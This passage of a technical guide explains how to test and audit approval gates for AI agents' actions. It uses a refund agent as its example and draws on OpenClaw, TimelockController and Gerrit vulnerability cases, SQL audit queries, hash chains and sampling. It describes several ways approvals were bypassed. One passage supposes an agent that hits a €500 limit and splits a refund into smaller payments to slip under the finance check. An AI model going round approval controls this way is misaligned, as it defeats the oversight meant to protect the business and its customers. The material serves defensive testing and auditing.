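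Several other faults came from having two forms of one command. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes approvals that identified a command by its displayed text, which could differ from the command OpenClaw ran. Version 2026.2.25 fixed that fault, which GitLab rates as high severity (8.8). On Windows, the approved text could leave out part of the command, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has Windows system.run approval mismatch on cmd.exe /c trailing arguments* (2026), which rates the fault 8.5. GitLab's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (2026), published in July, describes an automatic rule that could accept a command before the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, changed its meaning.

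A test that changes chosen fields can miss all of these, because the fault appears only with unusual input. The tester can instead generate many commands and compare what the approval covered with what the started program received:

```python
@given(commands())
def test_program_receives_what_was_approved(command):
    runner = TestRunner()
    approval = runner.approve(command)
    if runner.execute(approval, command) == "ran":
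        [received] = runner.received
        assert received == runner.covered_by(approval)
        assert show(received) == runner.screen(approval)
```

`commands()`, a generator written with the Hypothesis library, should produce extra spaces, empty arguments, accented letters and unusual variable names. `TestRunner` replaces the real command with a small harmless program that reports the arguments, directory and added variables it received from the operating system. The last line compares this report with the text on the review screen. `show` puts each argument in quotation marks so spaces are visible.

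The comparison must start from what the program received. If the test standardised names with the product's own function, both sides of the comparison would contain the same mistake and the test would pass. The test should also run on every operating system the product supports, since two of these faults depended on Windows conventions.

OpenClaw's developers added similar tests with version 2026.2.23. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* describes a fix that works out the exact arguments to run, then uses that same list for both the check and execution. Its regression tests compare the arguments checked with the arguments executed. The later faults show how hard it is to apply this fix everywhere, because each extra way of starting a command needs it too.

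### Binding everything and refusing the rest

The machine, environment and script fixes each extended the approval to cover an input it had left out. An approval that covers a list of inputs includes only those its designers thought of, so it may need another fix whenever somebody notices one they missed.

Alternatively, the executor can first prepare a complete description of what it will do, including the resolved program, the arguments, the directory, the environment, the machine and the contents of any file it will run. The reviewer sees this description, the digest covers it, and the executor later runs exactly what it describes. If any part can't be fixed in advance, the executor refuses to run. OpenClaw's fix for scripts applies this last rule by refusing when it can't identify one file to bind.

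A rule that requires exactly one file will refuse many legitimate programs, because they load dozens. Users who see too many refusals may turn approvals off. A partial solution is to run such programs from a read-only copy of the whole folder and include the copy's digest in the approval.

Even then, an approved program can fetch data over the network or behave differently later. OpenClaw's documentation calls its file binding "best-effort" and says it doesn't model everything a program might load. It also describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents, not as a security boundary between users, since anyone logged in to the gateway counts as a trusted operator. A company whose employees share a gateway therefore can't rely on approvals to protect them from one another.

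The number of advisories is weak evidence about how OpenClaw compares with other products. Four of those mentioned here appeared on the same day, 2 March, which may reflect a temporary increase in researchers' attention. A product with no published approval bugs may have had fewer people looking for them. The repeated fixes for the same problem, a mismatch between the approved command and the executed one, are more informative than the count.

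### Who may approve

Before OpenClaw 2026.2.2, someone with permission to write messages could approve commands through a chat command, although direct approval calls required a separate approver permission. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.2* (2026) traces this to the chat command's use of the gateway's own privileged connection. An old Linux call had the same kind of flaw, skipping a check that its successors made.

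GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions*, published on 2 July 2026, describes the later fault. When a Slack user tried to approve a plugin action, OpenClaw checked whether the user could approve commands. A user with permission to approve only commands could therefore approve plugin actions too.

The test for both starts from a list of every interface that can record an approval, such as the web page, the chat command and the API. For each interface and each kind of action, it submits an approval from an account that has every permission except the one required. The action must not run. Testing with an account that has no permissions would miss the Slack fault.

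### A check that came after the action

OpenZeppelin publishes a library of smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on a blockchain and often control money. One of them, TimelockController, delays sensitive changes so that people can examine them first. An account with the proposer role schedules a change, and once the delay has passed, an account with the executor role carries it out. Scheduling serves the same function as a person clicking "approve", because nothing should happen unless an authorised proposer has scheduled it.

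The contract identified each change by a digest of its target, amount and data, so an executor couldn't swap in a different change. But when several calls ran as a batch, the contract checked whether the batch was ready only after making the calls, and the calls could alter the data that the check read. As OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* explains, this order seemed safe because a failed check on a blockchain undoes everything the transaction has done.

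The fix adds a readiness check before the first call. OpenZeppelin kept the later check because without it a batch could run more than once. GitHub Advisory Database's *TimelockController vulnerability in OpenZeppelin Contracts* (2021) rates the fault critical, with the maximum score of 10.0. The fault affected versions from 3.3.0 until the fix in 3.4.2, and from 4.0.0 until the fix in 4.3.1. OpenZeppelin learned of it on 21 August 2021 and published the fix on 26 August.

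Upgrading the library wasn't enough to protect contracts already in use. Their owners had to move all assets and permissions to a new copy, or take the executor role away from accounts they didn't fully control. OpenZeppelin found 316 copies on five networks and classed 9 as critical and 38 as high risk, but it found no assets at risk in the critical ones.

The obvious regression test, which submits an unscheduled batch and expects an error, would have passed on the faulty version because the late check produces that error. A better test gives the unscheduled batch a single call that always fails with its own message. The correct contract refuses the batch before making the call, so the error must come from the readiness check rather than from the call, as it does on the faulty version.

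In the shop, the test is easier because a payment can't be undone. The test must confirm that the stand-in for the payment provider has received no calls by the time the executor refuses. A test that checks only the executor's response would pass an executor that makes the payment and then reports an error.

TimelockController had 100% line coverage, meaning its tests ran every line. At least one other maintainer had to review every change to the library, and security auditors examined major changes. The fault was in the order in which lines ran, which line coverage doesn't check. OpenZeppelin responded by requiring more reviewers for major changes and by examining more closely any complex function that acts before finishing its checks.

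### Approvals that carried over to later versions

Gerrit is a system for reviewing changes to software. A change usually goes through several versions, which Gerrit calls patch sets, and a reviewer approves one by voting +2. When a developer uploads a new version, a setting called `copyCondition` determines which votes Gerrit copies to it.

In April 2025, ChromeOS published a fault in the configuration of its own Gerrit projects, recorded in the US government's vulnerability database as *CVE-2025-1568* (NVD, 2025). Tenable, the security company that reported the fault, gives more detail in *Google Gerrit Unauthorized Access to Code Tickets Supply Chain Attack*. Any registered user could add a new version to an approved change, and the new version didn't need another review, although it was meant to. An approval for one piece of code could therefore cover another, so the record claim failed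 in the same way as when a €240.00 approval is used for €2,400.00.

Tenable reported the ChromeOS case on 18 October 2024, and Google confirmed the fix on 7 November. Tenable also lists 16 other project sites with the same problem, including those for the Dart language and the Bazel build tool. Google confirmed the fix for those sites in February 2025. It had changed the rules for copying votes and, according to SecurityWeek, limited who could add versions in the ChromeOS projects. Tenable rated the fault's severity high, while Google rated it medium. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

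The standard settings for copying votes are fairly strict. Gerrit's *Review Labels* explains that a code-review vote normally carries over only if the new version contains the same edits and message on a different starting point. Other settings are much looser:

| Setting | When Gerrit copies the vote |
|---|---|
| `changekind:NO_CHANGE` | Only the version's identifier differs |
| `changekind:TRIVIAL_REBASE` | The same edits apply to a different starting point |
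| `has:unchanged-files` | The list of files is the same, even if their contents differ |
| `is:ANY` or `changekind:REWORK` | Always |

The third setting is easy to misread because its name suggests that the files haven't changed. Even the second is a compromise, since the same edits can behave differently when the surrounding code changes. A deployment gate that is meant to guarantee approval of the exact result needs a new vote in that case too.

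Copying a rejection to a new version of a change is much safer than copying an approval, because the worst outcome is a delay. Gerrit applies a −2 vote to every version until the reviewer withdraws it.

Users had noticed the effect of loose settings earlier. In a message to a Gerrit mailing list, *human race between Code-Review+2 and new patchset*, Martí (2022) described a race between a reviewer's vote and a new version in a project whose setting was `is:ANY`. According to Gerrit's documentation, a vote on an outdated version carries over to newer ones if the setting permits it, so a reviewer can end up approving a version they haven't seen.

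The test approves one version, uploads a second with one line changed, and tries to merge the second. The test passes only if Gerrit blocks the merge. Each project needs its own run, even if the organisation-wide rule is correct, because a project that redefines a label replaces all the settings it would have inherited.

Gerrit 3.12 administrators can restrict vote copying across all projects, but the feature is still experimental. A second setting, meant for cases such as keeping all rejections, forces Gerrit to copy votes and overrides the restriction. If somebody sets it too broadly, approvals carry over again, so the test should run with the production settings.

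Red Hat's *Gerrit* (2026) describes a different Gerrit fault, which appeared in May 2026 and lets a logged-in user with certain permissions bypass code review. It rates the fault moderate, at 6.5. Testing how votes carry over wouldn't find it, because the change has no votes. Catching it requires a test that tries to submit unreviewed code by every route an ordinary account can use.

### Required refusals that no bug here covers

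The released bugs above already call for some of the hostile cases that Schrock's draft requires, such as a changed action or the wrong target system. Others concern the expiry, the policy version, the attempt's random number and the choice of approvers, which the draft's verification steps check. The remaining cases are easy to overlook:

| Case | Example in the shop | Required result |
|---|---|---|
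| Right employee, wrong agent | Another agent presents the approval given to the refund agent | Refused |
| Right agent, wrong employee | The refund agent uses it on behalf of somebody else | Refused |
| General confirmation | An employee clicked "OK" in a window that named no refund | Refused |
| Same person twice | One employee approves from two accounts | Refused |
| Plan grows after approval | The agent adds a second refund | New approval needed |
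| Inexact translation | The provider's format can't express the whole proposal | Nothing paid |

The general confirmation is worth testing even in simple systems. Many products already have an "Are you sure?" dialogue, and a developer may be tempted to treat its answer as an approval. The test completes the dialogue normally, then tries to use the result as approval for a specific refund.

For the translation case, suppose the proposal requires the refund to go to the original card, but an older payment interface has no field for the destination. The proposal's digest still matches, but the outgoing request omits the destination the person approved. The executor must stop instead of sending the incomplete request.

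The draft also distinguishes between reusing the original request for approval, reusing the permission that a server issued after it, and repeating the action at the executor. A single "replay" test could pass because the system rejects the reused request, even though the other two kinds of repetition still work. The suite therefore needs a separate test for each, with the earlier steps valid.

### How people found these bugs

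None of the records credits an automated test with finding its bug. Outside reporters found the TimelockController fault and the 2025 Gerrit fault. The advisories also credit outside reporters for three bugs in OpenClaw: the missing machine, the missing environment and the variable names. The records don't identify who found the bugs involving the caller's approval fields, the script files and the displayed text, so a reporter, a review or a test could have found them.

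Each test in the table below is reconstructed from a published description of the fault, and none of the sources reports running it on the affected version. Such a test is also much easier to write once somebody has pointed to the missing field. A team that maintains one of these products can get stronger evidence by running the test on both the last faulty release and the corrected one. Other teams can remove the corresponding check from a copy of their own executor and run the test on that.

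| Bug | Violated claim | Test that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: approval fields from the caller | Path | Send approval fields without an approval |
| OpenClaw: machine | Record | Approve for one machine, run on another |
| OpenClaw: environment | Record | Approve, then change one variable |
| OpenClaw: script files | Record | Approve, then edit a script whose runner isn't on the list |
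| OpenClaw: displayed text | Record | Compare the screen with the arguments received |
| OpenClaw: variable names | Record | Compare the binding with the variables received |
| OpenClaw: approver's permission | Path | Approve through each interface without the required permission |
| TimelockController | Path | Run an unscheduled batch and require the readiness error first |
| Gerrit, 2025 | Record | Approve one version, then merge a changed one |
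| Gerrit, 2026 | Path | Submit unreviewed code by every available route |

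## Auditing past actions against stored approvals

An audit examines what the system has already done. For the refund agent, it takes every refund that left the shop's account and looks for the stored approval that allowed it. Because the audit starts from the payments, it can find one made by any route, including a script nobody remembered.

### Starting from the payments

The audit has to start from the payments in the provider's ledger and look for the approval of each. The more obvious method, tracing each approval to its payment, misses payments that have no approval. Suppose the nightly job has paid 40 refunds with its own key, and none of them has a row in the approvals table. An auditor who starts from that table never sees these refunds, and the audit passes.

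Financial auditors make the same distinction. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US standard on audit evidence, lists occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) and completeness (nothing is missing from the records) among the claims a company makes about its accounts. An auditor can test occurrence by picking an entry and looking for the event behind it, but to test completeness, the auditor has to start from something outside the records.

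SAICA (2017), the South African institute of chartered accountants, explains this "direction of testing" with an example from the international standards. If a company may have failed to record some of its debts, checking the recorded debts won't reveal the missing ones, but unpaid invoices, later payments and suppliers' statements may. The accountancy body ACCA lists checking recorded debts against invoices, instead of looking for unrecorded debts, as a mistake auditors make.

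In the shop, the approvals table may be incomplete, and the payments are events outside it. Tracing approvals to payments can still find customers who never got their money because the executor crashed after consuming the approval record.

### Getting the full list of payments

The provider's ledger is strong evidence because neither the agent nor the shop's staff can edit it. The PCAOB's standard generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than a company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. If an employee downloads the ledger and emails it as a spreadsheet, rows can go missing before the auditor receives it. The auditor should download the ledger with a read-only key and compare the number of payments and their total with the provider's statement.

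A ledger covers only one account, so the shop's auditor needs a list of every account that can send money to customers, including those at providers the shop no longer uses. ACCA suggests watching a client log in to online banking to see whether any unfamiliar accounts appear.

### The matching procedure

Matching is easiest if the executor sends the approval record's identifier with each payment and the provider stores it. Matching on order and amount alone is too loose, because an unapproved €240.00 refund could match the approval for another €240.00 refund on the same order. The auditor can use a shared order and amount to look for an explanation, but shouldn't count them as a match.

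1. For each approval record, verify the signature, the approver's authority and the digest of the stored proposal. Put the records that pass into a table, here called `verified_approvals`.
2. Look up the approval record that each payment names.
3. Compare the order, payee, amount and currency in the ledger with the approved proposal.
4. Compare the times, look for earlier payments on the same record, and check that the approver isn't the person who asked for the refund.

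A script does step 1, and one query can do the rest:

```sql
WITH matched AS (
  SELECT p.id, p.paid_at, a.id AS approval, a.approved_at, a.expires_at,
         a.approver IN (a.initiator, a.requested_by) AS self_approved,
         (p.order_no, p.payee, p.amount, p.currency) IS DISTINCT FROM
         (a.order_no, a.payee, a.amount, a.currency) AS differs,
         row_number() OVER (PARTITION BY a.id ORDER BY p.paid_at, p.id) AS use_no
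  FROM provider_payments p
  LEFT JOIN verified_approvals a ON a.id = p.approval_ref
)
SELECT id, CASE
    WHEN approval IS NULL       THEN 'no record'
    WHEN differs                THEN 'differs from approval'
    WHEN approved_at > paid_at  THEN 'approved after payment'
    WHEN paid_at > expires_at   THEN 'approval expired'
    WHEN use_no > 1             THEN 'approval already used'
    WHEN self_approved          THEN 'approved by initiator'
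    ELSE 'match' END AS result
FROM matched;
```

The `LEFT JOIN` keeps payments that have no approval. An ordinary join would drop them, and the audit would pass after missing them, as would an audit that starts from approvals. The query counts the uses of each approval record from the ledger instead of relying on the executor's `used_at` field, because an executor that pays twice may also fail to record the second use.

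Each payment gets only the first result that applies, so an investigator should rerun all the checks on any payment the query flags. Before relying on the query, the tester should add one payment for each type of fault to a copy of the ledger and confirm that the query finds them all.

### Nine exceptions among 1,000 payments

Suppose the shop made 1,000 refunds last quarter. The query matches 991 of them to one valid approval each and reports the other nine:

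| Result | Payments | What it points to | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 3 | A route around the gate | Owner of the provider account |
| Differs from the approved digest | 2 | An executor that pays without comparing | Executor's developers |
| Approved after payment | 1 | Clock error, or an approval added later | Internal auditor |
| Reuses a consumed approval | 2 | A fault in consuming or recovery | Executor's developers and finance |
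| Approved by its initiator | 1 | A missing check in the approval service | Someone outside that person's team |

If a payment has no approval record, the provider's log should show which key or account made it. Suppose two such payments came from the nightly job's key and one from a staff account on the provider's website. The owner of the provider account should immediately cancel the key and remove the staff account's permission to make payments, because both routes otherwise stay open during the investigation. If the executor's own key made the payment, its developers have to find out why. Payments made with the emergency credential also lack an approval record, so someone has to match each one with the record of who retrieved the credential.

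If a refund in the ledger differs from the approved digest, the executor paid something other than what was approved, because step 1 has already confirmed the stored proposal's digest. In one case it paid €2,400.00 instead of €240.00, and in the other it paid the right amount to the wrong card. The developers should stop the executor until they understand why, since it may do the same with the next refund. The difference may be harmless if the ledger shows amounts after currency conversion.

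If a refund's approval is recorded two seconds after the payment, the clocks are probably out of sync. If it is recorded three hours after, somebody approved the refund after it had gone out, perhaps to make the records look complete. The payment remains an exception in both cases, because a later approval can't have controlled it. The auditor should ask the approver to explain who requested the approval and why.

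Two approvals were each used twice, so two customers received their refund twice. The developers should look for a race condition between workers, a second database of used approvals, or a retry after the provider had deleted the idempotency key. Finance has to ask the customers for the extra money back.

The self-approved refund may have been correct, but it deserves more attention than its size suggests. According to SAICA's guidance, which cites the international standard on fraud, a case of fraud is unlikely to be isolated, so the investigator should look at every refund this employee requested or approved. *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans's study of one organisation's controls, includes a similar analysis to find employees involved in several potential violations.

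The manager claimed that no refund goes out without approval, but three did. A success rate of 99.1% would therefore be a misleading summary.

### A log that the agent cannot write

*Internal Auditing and Process Mining* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi) shows what a system's log adds to the documents people fill in. In its example, Mike enters an invoice for $100 on 12 February at 8:23 and dates it 10 February. At 8:43 John changes the amount to $120, and a minute later he signs it. The finished invoice shows $120, a signature and the wrong date. Only the log shows when Mike entered the invoice and that John changed the amount just before signing.

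The log is useful because the system writes it automatically and independently of the person under audit. Jans and colleagues don't consider the case where that person can alter the log, because any audit would then be vulnerable. An agent process that writes its own log creates the same vulnerability. In the shop, only the approval service and the executor should be able to add entries, and neither should be able to change or delete them.

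A database administrator could still edit old entries. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including in each entry's digest the digest of the entry before it:

```python
def head_after(entries):
    head = "0" * 64
    for entry in entries:
        head = digest(head.encode() + canonical(entry))
    return head

assert head_after(log[:saved_count]) == saved_head
```

If somebody changes or removes an old entry, every later digest changes, including the last one, called the head. An administrator can still hide the edit by recomputing those digests, so the auditor has to keep the head and the number of entries somewhere the administrator can't reach, and save new values regularly. Entries added since the last save aren't protected yet. In Schrock's draft, each approval record contains a similar link, the digest of the log's most recent receipt.

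### Proving that one record is in the log

Verifying a hash chain requires reading every entry, which is a problem if an outside auditor should see only one customer's refund. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check that record without reading the others. With four records, the log computes a digest of each record, then a digest of each pair of digests, and finally a digest of those two results, called the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, it provides the digest of the fourth record and the digest of the first pair. The auditor combines these with the digest of the third record and compares the result with the saved root.

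This inclusion proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. The proof needs ten digests for 1,000 records and 20 for a million. In Schrock's draft, the final receipt includes such a proof and a signed checkpoint of the log, so another company can verify the receipt without access to the shop's systems.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that the log is complete or that the payment happened, so it can't replace the match against the provider's ledger. A dishonest operator could also give different auditors different roots, but the auditors can detect this by comparing the roots they received.

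### Keys and policies as they stood at the time

The audit has to check each refund against the keys and rules in force on the day it was approved. If a shift lead could approve up to €500 in March and only €200 from June, a €240.00 refund approved in March is still valid, but an audit that applied the June limit would wrongly flag it. If the shop had raised the limit instead, an audit that applied the new limit would miss refunds that broke the old one.

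The shop therefore has to keep the text of every policy version, the dates when each approver's key and authority began and ended, and the version of the canonical form. Without the canonical form's version, a software update that changes how amounts are written could make every old digest appear wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the version of the review screen, so an auditor can reconstruct what the reviewer saw. Their replay of recorded cases depended on such stored evidence.

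A thief who obtains a reviewer's key in June can sign an approval dated March, and both the signature and the key's dates will look correct. An auditor who saved the log's head or root in March can detect the forgery, because the log didn't contain the record at that time.

### Clock differences

The approval service and the payment provider each use their own clock. If the provider's clock is three seconds slow, a payment made one second after the approval appears two seconds before it. The audit can allow for the largest difference the shop has measured, but too large an allowance would hide approvals that were in fact given after the payment. An allowance of ten seconds may be reasonable between two well-kept servers, but ten minutes would not be. Schrock's draft calls for absolute time, where it matters, to come from an independent authority instead of the operator of the approval service.

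An auditor can also establish the order without relying on clocks if the executor sends the provider a digest of the complete approval record, including the signature. That digest can't be computed until the approver has signed, so finding it in the ledger entry shows that the approval came first, as long as nobody can edit the entry later. The record's identifier can't prove this if the approval service assigns it when the review begins.

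### A row for the outcome

An approval record contains a decision, but the payment may never have been made. The executor should therefore add a second row with the result, the time and the provider's payment number, leaving the original decision unchanged.

| Decision | Outcome row | Provider's ledger | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Paid | Paid | Normal case |
| Approved | None | Paid | Executor crashed after paying |
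| Approved | None | Nothing | Executor never paid, so the customer is waiting |
| Approved | Paid | Nothing | False outcome, or a payment from another account |
| Rejected | Any | Paid | The rejection didn't stop the refund |
| None | Any | Paid | A payment went round the gate |

The outcome row records only what the executor reported, so the ledger takes priority when the two disagree. When a payment has no outcome row, Bindschaedler and colleagues have the workflow block further actions on the same target, such as another refund, or ask for a new review.

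### How much a sample can show

Auditors often examine a random sample because reading every file takes too long. If a fraction p of all payments lack a valid approval, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is about (1 − p)^n. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If auditors find no such payments in a sample of 300, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 1%. In general, the bound after finding none is close to 3/n.

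The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2025) uses smaller samples for testing controls. If a sample of 45 items has no deviations, the auditor can conclude with 90% confidence that the deviation rate is at most 5%. The same conclusion requires 78 items if there is one deviation and 105 if there are two.

Such limits are too loose for an approval gate. If the shop pays 100,000 refunds a year, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with nearly 1,000 unapproved payments. In the quarter with nine exceptions, a sample of 45 would miss all nine about 66% of the time. A sample of 300 would usually catch at least one of the nine, but would miss all three payments that had no record about a third of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 payments and find no exceptions.

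The shop doesn't have to accept the limits of sampling, since a query can compare every payment with its approval. The PCAOB's standard gives procedures that can be automated as one example of when auditors might examine every item. Sampling is still useful for judgements that a query can't make, such as whether the customer was entitled to the refund. The sample has to be drawn at random from the payments. If auditors pick payments that look suspicious, they can't project the results to the rest.

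Under GAO's manual, an item counts as a deviation if the auditor can't test it or find good alternative evidence. This rule also suits a full match. A payment whose approval record the shop deleted after 90 days is therefore a deviation, so the shop needs to keep its records for longer than the period between audits.

### Small payments that add up

Each payment can match a valid approval while the payments together break the shop's rules. Suppose refunds above €500 need the finance team's approval. A shift lead approves five refunds of €480 to the same card in one week, so €2,400 goes out without finance seeing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model that receives an error about the €500 limit may try a smaller amount.

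A second query adds up the smaller refunds to each payee over any seven days:

```sql
SELECT * FROM (
  SELECT payee, currency, paid_at, sum(amount) OVER (
           PARTITION BY payee, currency ORDER BY paid_at
           RANGE BETWEEN INTERVAL '7 days' PRECEDING AND CURRENT ROW
         ) AS week_total
  FROM provider_payments WHERE amount <= 500) t
WHERE week_total > 500;
```

A moving window is better than calendar weeks, which would miss refunds split between Sunday and Monday. The auditor should also total payments by approver and by requester, because someone can spread refunds over several cards. If the shop pays refunds under €10 automatically, it needs a daily total for those too, because a thousand refunds of €9 would come to €9,000 without anyone having looked at them.

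A person needs to review these totals, since a good customer may return several items in a week. The same principle applies in financial auditing, where SAICA tells auditors to assess errors together even when each is too small to matter alone. ACCA lists failing to do this as another common weakness. The shop can also prevent large totals by having the executor count recent refunds when it applies the limit.

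### Conformance checking

The matching query covers only payments and approvals. To check other steps, such as whether the rules check ran before the review, the auditor can use conformance checking, a branch of process mining (the analysis of event logs from business systems). Conformance checking compares recorded runs with a model of how the process should work, to find runs that broke the model's rules. Comparing traces with the extracted graph serves a different purpose, which is to test whether the graph is complete.

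*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) names three main groups of methods:

- **Rule-based methods** test each run against separate rules, such as "no payment before an approval".
- **Token replay** runs the recorded steps through a model such as a Petri net and counts the tokens that are missing when a step needs them or left over at the end.
- **Alignment** finds the permitted run closest to the recorded one and lists the differences.

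The methods also give each run a fitness, which measures how well the run follows the model. A common formula for token replay is ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p), where m tokens are missing out of c consumed and r are left over out of p produced. For example, a refund might go through start, draft, check, pay, end when the model has review before pay. Replay produces six tokens and consumes six, including those that mark the start and end of the run. One is missing because pay needed a token from review, and one is left over in front of review. The fitness is 5/6, or about 83%.

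A run can have a high fitness score even if it includes a payment that nobody approved. If three of 1,000 runs have this fault and the rest are perfect, the average fitness is above 99.9%. For an approval gate, the auditor should ignore the average and list every run that broke the rule.

Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023) describes how auditors used process mining to examine an organisation's purchasing. They checked order and invoice releases for all 2,550 cases from 2019. In about 7% of the cases (roughly 180), the invoice came before the order. The auditors concluded that some employees had bought things without prior authorisation. Checking only that each invoice had an order would have missed these cases, because the orders existed by the time of the audit.

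A further 1.4% of cases had nothing recorded after the order. These appeared to be orders whose cancellation nobody had recorded, so even a complete set of cases can have gaps in its data. Fluxicon sells process-mining software, so it has a reason to publish successes. One organisation's figures also can't show how common such purchases are elsewhere.

The result also depends on what the auditor treats as one case. Suppose a customer's message leads to two refunds but only one approval. If the whole message is the case, the log contains an approval followed by two payments, which satisfies the rule "no payment before an approval". If each payment is its own case, the second has no approval. Jans and colleagues call the choice of case one of two critical steps in building a log, along with deciding which activities to include. A log built only from approvals would again omit payments that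 were never approved.

### Compared with prevention

The audit's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's model of the system. A search of the workflow graph covers only the edges in the graph, and a credential test covers only the identities somebody thought to try. The audit can also find an unapproved payment made with a key on an old laptop, provided the payment appears in the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a misplaced gate, where the running program has a route outside the validated plan but the plan still looks fully covered. The audit flags a payment made through that route because it has no stored approval.

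An audit finds an unapproved payment only after the money has gone. How much more goes out depends on how soon somebody looks, so a quarterly audit could leave the nightly job's key active for almost three months. The same query can run every hour and raise an alarm for each new exception. Some actions, such as publishing a customer's address, cannot be undone, so even an early alarm helps only to stop the next one.

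A clean audit is also weak evidence that the gate works. According to GAO's manual, finding no errors in tests of transactions isn't evidence that the related controls are effective. There may have been no errors because nobody attempted an unapproved refund that quarter. The shop still needs the tests that change the amount or remove the approval and check that the executor refuses.

Guarded actions other than payments also need a record outside the system, because an audit can't find an unapproved action that was never recorded there. A deployment should appear in the hosting provider's activity log, a publication in the website's revision history and a deletion in the storage provider's access log. Some of these logs are off by default or keep entries for only a few weeks, so the team should check their settings before relying on an audit.
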